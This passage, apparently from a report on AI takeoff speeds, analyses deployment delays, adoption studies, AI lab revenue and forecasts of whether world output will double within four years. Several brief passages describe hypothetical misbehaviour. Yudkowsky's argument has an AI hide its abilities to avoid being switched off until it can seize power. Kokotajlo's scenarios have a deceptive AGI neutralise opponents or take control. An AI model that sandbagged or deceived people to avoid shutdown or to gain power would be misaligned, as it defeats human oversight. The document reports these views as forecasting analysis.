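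METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, though the data were also consistent with their taking 9% more. METR considered the new results unreliable because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI may have helped most with those tasks.

If the change is real, it supports Patel's argument that early systems had little effect because they lacked ability. The developers in the first experiment chose to use AI when allowed, and it slowed them down, so wider adoption among similar developers would have reduced output.

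Even a large increase in coding speed may add little to the amount of finished software. Suppose a programmer spends a quarter of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing changes with colleagues. If AI triples the speed of writing code and changes nothing else, a project takes five sixths as long, and the programmer can finish 20% more projects. The rest of the job limits the gain, even if every programmer adopts the tool on the day it appears.

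Effects on pay and employment should appear once firms reorganise. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, looked for these effects in Denmark. In 2023 and 2024, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records for about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours worked, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

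Users in the study reported saving about 3% of their time. If half of all workers used chatbots and each turned that saving into extra output, total output would rise by only about 1.5%. Chatbot use was 47% among workers whose employers did not encourage it and 83% among those whose employers did, which suggests that managers can shorten the early part of the adoption delay considerably. However, the Danish records showed no effect on pay even where use was common.

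The study ended before the systems of 2026 existed, so it provides little evidence about how strongly those systems will affect employment. But it is good evidence that a technology can reach most of the workers it suits within two years and leave the official statistics almost unchanged.

### AI laboratories as users

Davidson expected AI research to adopt new systems with little delay, and the release dates support this. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it and 15 weeks before ordinary customers got a comparable model. Staff began using it after a 24-hour review. An insurer would need much longer, whereas the laboratory already has suitable data and software, and its staff know what the model can do.

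Anthropic's own staff still took time to change how they worked. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. Most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. These are estimates by people who build the product, and the METR experiment shows that such estimates can be far from measured times.

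Google said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code, and in early 2026 it put the share at about half, with engineers reviewing the results. Digital Trends reports that Google later claimed Argon had increased the code changes submitted by its AI agents by more than 35% and reduced the number that engineers had to reverse by nearly a third. Engineers also used Argon to reorganise hundreds of files in Chromium, the roughly 40 million lines of code underlying Google's Chrome browser.

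The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research, because researchers also choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. AI may also write code that nobody would have thought worth writing before, which raises its share without replacing human work.

Safety rules have begun to lengthen even this short delay. Scripps News reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. If a new generation takes 26 weeks to build, and work on it cannot start during the wait, the cycle lengthens by about 8%, to 28 weeks. The wait is tiny compared with the delay in an insurance company, but it would apply to every generation of AI.

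Keeping future models inside the laboratories would have the opposite effect on the rest of the economy. Research could continue with a two-week delay while customers waited indefinitely, as in Davidson's case of laboratories that put off selling their best systems. Exame reports that Anthropic says internal use does not remove a model's risks, so the company may restrict internal use too.

Some of a model's work can reach the public even if the model is not released. Exame also reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude. A laboratory could also sell drug designs or software from a system it considers too dangerous to release. The delay before the model's release would then be longer than the delay before its first economic effect, though a few such products could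 provide only a small part of what general access would allow.

### Revenue compared with world output

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was earning about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. In April, Anthropic said its revenue was running at $30 billion a year. Both annual figures are extrapolated from a recent month or so of self-reported revenue. Together they come to $54 billion, a little under 0.05% of world output of roughly $117 trillion, and five times as much would still be less than 0.25%.

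Revenue is only a rough guide to AI's contribution to output. It understates the contribution when, for example, an insurer pays $1 million for AI and saves $5 million. Free users also add nothing to subscription revenue. But revenue can overstate the contribution too, because some of it pays for electricity and chips that other companies produce, and some comes from customers who are only experimenting. Anthropic's stock-market value, which Scripps News put at about $1.3 trillion in late November, depends on what investors expect the company to earn and is not part of yearly output.

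Revenue growth may matter more than the amount of revenue. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. In Christiano's two-part economy, AI output that kept growing at that rate would fail the doubling test even with a constant deployment delay. But a company can grow tenfold by winning customers from rivals, and tenfold growth becomes impossible as revenue approaches the size of the economy.

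Revenue also reflects both improvements in AI and changes in how long firms take to adopt it. An insurer that doubles its spending on AI may have bought a better model or finished integrating the one it had. Rapid sales growth therefore does not show that adoption delays are falling.

### Comparing one generation with the next

To find out whether the deployment delay is shrinking, researchers would need three dates for each generation of models, all for the same kind of work: when a model could do the work, when firms could buy it, and when it was doing, say, half of that work across an industry. They would also have to separate firms that were upgrading from firms that had never used AI.

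Upgrades are often very quick. An existing ChatGPT subscriber on a suitable plan can start using Astra by selecting it from a menu. Engadget notes that at a large company, an administrator may also have to allow access. But the company has already connected its files and trained its staff.

The invented figures below show how such upgrades could create a misleading trend among insurers.

| Model released in | Share of insurers already using AI | Time to adopt, existing users | Time to adopt, new users | Average |
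|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 12 months | 36 months | 31 months |
| 2026 | 60% | 1 month | 34 months | 14 months |

The average delay falls by more than half, but insurers that are new to AI adopt it only two months faster. As with generations of mobile networks, fast upgrades alone would not let AGI overtake earlier systems across the economy. The delay for new users would also have to fall sharply.

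None of the surveys described here measures how quickly people adopt each new generation of AI tools. The Census question does not distinguish a firm that uses an old chatbot from one that uses the latest agent. Counts of ChatGPT users combine everyone, whenever they joined and whichever model they use. The repeated METR experiment compares generations of tools, but it measures how much faster people work once they have them.

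The closest evidence on adoption is Amodei's account of large companies buying Claude Code faster than they bought Anthropic's earlier products. This covers only one company's sales, and most of the integration work remains after the purchase. A survey could go further by asking firms which model they use for each kind of work, when they started using it and what, if anything, it replaced.

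## Forecasts and surveys: what probabilities people give, and how earlier ones have fared

Nobody has measured how quickly firms adopt each new generation of AI, so forecasts of the doubling test depend heavily on judgment. Forecasters disagree about more than deployment delays, and some would expect the same result however long the delays were.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Davidson

According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before. Starting from 24 years, doubling times would fall to 12, 6, 3 and then 1.5 years, so the economy would easily pass the test. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His forecast depends partly on delays, because people have to put gradually improving AI to use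 before much better systems replace it.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky predicted that economic growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, and that an AGI building molecular machines could push it off that trend permanently. He expected no four-year doubling of output before then, partly because regulators are slow and partly because he expected AI's abilities to jump. Because he expected that jump, he would probably have made the same prediction even if regulators approved every product immediately.

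Another of his reasons was that AI might hide its abilities. Suppose a system aims to seize power and will be strong enough to do so in a year. If people would switch it off once they found out, its best strategy is to appear weaker until then. Growth would stay below what the system could produce, then jump. In the statistics, this would look like a long deployment delay, but faster purchasing or lighter regulation would not shorten it.

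A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, tried to summarise why Yudkowsky would put the chance of passing far below 30%. Someone must build AI that can double output in four years, and it must not lead to superintelligence within those four years. Firms must use it for a wide range of work, and regulators must let them. If there were five such conditions, each independently 80% likely, the chance of meeting all five would be 33%. But the conditions are probably related, because AI that could double the economy would give firms a strong reason to use it and governments a strong reason to allow it.

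Davidson's central guess in 2023 was close to the boundary, and he gave more than a 20% chance of a clear failure. He also thought it plausible that every doubling would take more than half as long as the one before, which would be even more gradual than Christiano's best guess.

These forecasts leave out various possible deployment delays. But delays directly affect his estimate of a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity, because that estimate compares what AI has done with what it can do.

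### How short timelines affect the test

Other LessWrong commenters expect the economy to fail the test because they think superintelligence is near. Around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, one wrote that recent progress had made failure more likely. This commenter expected superintelligence to double world output in a year or less, and thought pre-AGI systems would have too little time to double it first. Another was willing to bet at two to one against Christiano's prediction, because developers were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value.

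Suppose pre-AGI systems take three years to spread and superintelligence takes one. The first one-year doubling then begins a year after superintelligence arrives. For a four-year doubling to finish before that, it must begin at least three years before superintelligence arrives, and the systems that start it must exist at least six years before superintelligence arrives.

| Superintelligence arrives | Four-year doubling must begin | The AI that starts it must exist |
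|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | Within 2 years | A year ago |
| In 10 years | Within 7 years | Within 4 years |
| In 20 years | Within 17 years | Within 14 years |

If superintelligence is five years away, the economy can pass only if sufficiently powerful AI is already spreading or spreads in much less than three years. This holds even if AI progresses gradually.

The argument is weaker if a shortage of robots and power stations leaves time for the economy to double over four years after superintelligence arrives. Factories might be quicker to build with superintelligence, but not simply because it arrives soon.

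In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil gives a median of 20 years until the full automation of remote work. Extrapolating the growth in AI's economic impact gives about a decade, but he expects that growth to slow. Twenty years would leave time for a four-year doubling even if pre-AGI systems took ten years to spread, provided they were useful enough.

Matthew Barnett, who has written several AI forecasts, argued in 2021 that deployment delays are a reason to expect long timelines. Most technologies take decades after their initial development to have wide effects, and he expected regulation to slow AI as it had slowed nuclear power. He also thought people were overestimating how general current AI was.

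One objection is that only the date of AGI's development matters, however long it takes to spread. But people can still intervene until AI has wide effects, so the date of those effects matters too. Another critic accepted that delays should lengthen forecasts, but only by about five years, too little to put transformative AI 50 years away.

Barnett's argument is about when growth will speed up. If every system takes ten years longer to spread, the four-year and one-year doublings both come ten years later, and the result of the test need not change. In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), he was inclined to bet weakly on transformative AI before 2039, assuming no coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes or fundamental errors in his reasoning. His dates refer to AI that could raise world growth above 30% a year. He thought AI could be general and dangerous well before it could do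 that.

The economist Tyler Cowen also bases his forecast on the history of technology. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he says that electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread, and that AI will probably be faster. He adds that output growth has historically been remarkably smooth. Yudkowsky agrees but draws the opposite conclusion, that there will be no warning in output before AI changes everything. Past smoothness is consistent with both views.

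### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The question on the doubling test, Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), has been open since March 2018. In April 2025, 221 forecasters together gave a 57% chance that the economy would pass the test. The estimate was still 57% that October, but only one more person had submitted a forecast by then, so it may not reflect much of what happened in AI that year. On the companion question, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), 45 forecasters gave a 61% chance. Both questions are about actual output, so their answers should include the effects of any delays.

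The 57% is hard to reconcile with the forecasts on a simpler question. In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020), 92 forecasters gave a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. Passing the test by 2050 requires such a doubling, so by this forecast the chance of passing by then is at most 43%.

Forecasters may have been estimating the chance of passing if output does double that fast. In that case, the two answers imply roughly a 25% chance of passing by 2050, just under a 20% chance of failing, and a 57% chance that output does not double in any four-year period before then. The groups who answered the two questions may also have disagreed.

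Another question, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), measures the gap between AI's abilities and its effects. Its 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. The remaining 42% includes both delays and lasting limits. The median forecast on a related question was 3.4 years from AGI to the first year in which output is 25% above its previous peak.

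A gap of that length would leave room for a four-year doubling after AGI but would not guarantee one. If growth were 5%, 10%, 15% and 25% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, output would rise by only 66%, short of a doubling. If one more year of 50% growth came before the one-year doubling, growth in the four years before it would be 10%, 15%, 25% and 50%, and output would multiply by about 2.4.

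### Growth forecasts from economists and AI experts

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts from companies and policy organisations, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They asked about AI's abilities separately from its effect on the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

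Respondents first gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration could delay its use. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Respondents then forecast output growth overall and under each scenario.

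| Group | Median growth per year, 2045–2049, overall | In the rapid scenario | Time to double at the rapid-scenario rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 18 years |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 16 years |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 13 years |

The median respondent in every group expects growth far below the 19% a year needed for a four-year doubling, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The typical respondent therefore expects neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling in these periods. People arguing over which will come first tend to ignore this possibility.

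Economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that some noted that productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and personal computers spread. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more.

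Delays alone cannot easily explain these answers. A 15-year delay after 2030 would end in 2045, yet economists' median growth forecast for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% in 2025–2029 to 3.5% in 2045–2049. They must expect adoption to take much longer than 15 years, to be spread so evenly over time that growth never surges, or to have limited effects even once complete.

The survey could miss growth fast enough to matter for the doubling test. It covered only two five-year periods, so a surge in the late 2030s could fall between them. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% a year when they combined respondents' probability distributions, although some experts forecast much more. The combined distributions therefore don't show how much probability respondents gave to growth of 19%. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours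 on average, and people with unusual views on AI may have been more or less willing to spend that long on it.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. This makes deployment an important part of the dispute, though the survey did not separate delays from permanent bottlenecks.

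Forecasting output from surveys that cover only AI abilities requires an assumption about deployment delays. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for AI outperforming people at every task was 2047. The effects of such AI would arrive around 2048 if it took one year to spread, or around 2067 if it took 20 years.

### Christiano's revenue forecast

In 2023, Christiano proposed judging the dispute by how much economic impact AI has before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff was slow, he expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before that point. He guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and were on track to reach $10 billion in two to three years, if not sooner.

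Revenue grew faster than that. By spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a combined rate of about $54 billion a year. Christiano also thought the technology of 2023 could eventually earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further improvement. The 2026 figures can't be used to test that claim, because customers were paying for much better systems.

Christiano used revenue to update the odds between slow and fast takeoff. For illustration, he supposed that if takeoff is fast, AI's yearly impact beforehand could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each tenfold step. Revenue of $R$ dollars a year without a takeoff then rules out this share of the range:

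$$\frac{\log_{10} R - 7}{6}.$$

The more of the range revenue rules out, the more the evidence favours a slow takeoff, which would almost certainly produce such revenue.

| Yearly revenue without a takeoff | Share of the range ruled out | Increase in the odds of a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5-fold |
| $10 billion | 50% | 2-fold |
| $54 billion | 62% | 2.6-fold |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6-fold |

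Starting from a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, revenue of $54 billion would lower it to about 16%.

Steven Byrnes rejected the assumption that expecting a fast takeoff committed him to any forecast of what weaker AI would earn. He said people had known for decades that simple AI could do some useful work, such as rough translation, and the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year. He thought it would have been very unreasonable to predict that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion, so he learned little when AI passed that figure.

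Christiano answered that Byrnes still needed a view on where the revenue of weaker AI would level off, and should explain why if he thought it could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. His request is fair, but Byrnes's objection greatly weakens the calculation, because someone who always expected pre-AGI systems to earn a few hundred billion dollars has no reason to change their mind at $54 billion.

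The revenue figures favour Christiano over anyone who expected AI to earn almost nothing until just before AGI. They are much weaker evidence about the doubling test, because AI revenue can rise without total output rising. If an insurer cancels a $1 million contract with a call centre and spends the money on AI, AI revenue rises by $1 million, but the insurer may handle no more calls than before. Total output rises only if the AI does more or better work, or if the call centre's staff go on to produce something else. Christiano acknowledged that, on his usual definition, events would not strictly rule out a fast takeoff until AI's impact reached about $100 trillion a year.

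The speed of revenue growth could even count against him. Revenue grew roughly fourfold a year, from about $1 billion in 2023 to a yearly rate of $54 billion in spring 2026. In the earlier calculation that added AI output to human output, growth could be no faster than about threefold a year to pass the test. The result therefore depends on how much growth slows before AI produces a substantial share of world output.

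### Whether output is the right thing to forecast

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come before growth speeds up, because transforming the economy requires factories, new products and cheap AI for millions of jobs, while a single expensive system might be enough to win a political struggle. He compares this with European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

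One of Kokotajlo's scenarios depends on deployment delays. AI that could speed up growth takes several years to spread, while a later, deceptive AGI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. Growth then goes from 3% to 300% a year without passing through 30%, so the economy fails the test. Yet people have had years of warnings from profitable weaker systems, and many groups have advanced AI. He considers this a slow takeoff in the ways that matter.

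In his opposite scenario, a government gathers enormous computing power and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon gains control but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. The economy passes the test even though people have little time to prepare.

The usual reply is that world output is concrete and easy to measure, whereas a point of no return may be hard to identify even afterwards. Kokotajlo prefers an imprecise definition of the right thing, and he thinks the stock-market value of leading AI projects would be a better indicator than output. Davidson still reports output measures because output is related to military power and technological progress, but he puts more emphasis on AI's abilities.

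Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests measuring progress in physical technologies, such as batteries and robotics, by how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year brings. This would capture laboratory advances before factories could use them, but it would be harder to measure than output.

Output is also harder to measure when prices change very unevenly. Suppose people spend $100 on a fixed basket of goods, half of it on things AI can make and half on things it can't. If the AI-made half becomes ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, so $100 buys 1.8 times as much. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs just over $50, so $100 buys almost exactly twice as much. Output measured this way barely reflects the difference between a tenfold and a 10,000-fold improvement.

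Statisticians update their baskets, which changes the exact figures, but very cheap goods still get little weight. This low weighting could make the economy more likely to fail the test. Pre-AGI systems might make software and entertainment much cheaper for years with little effect on measured output, and AGI might then lower the cost of nearly everything else. Measured growth would jump when AGI came into use, even if each system took equally long to spread.
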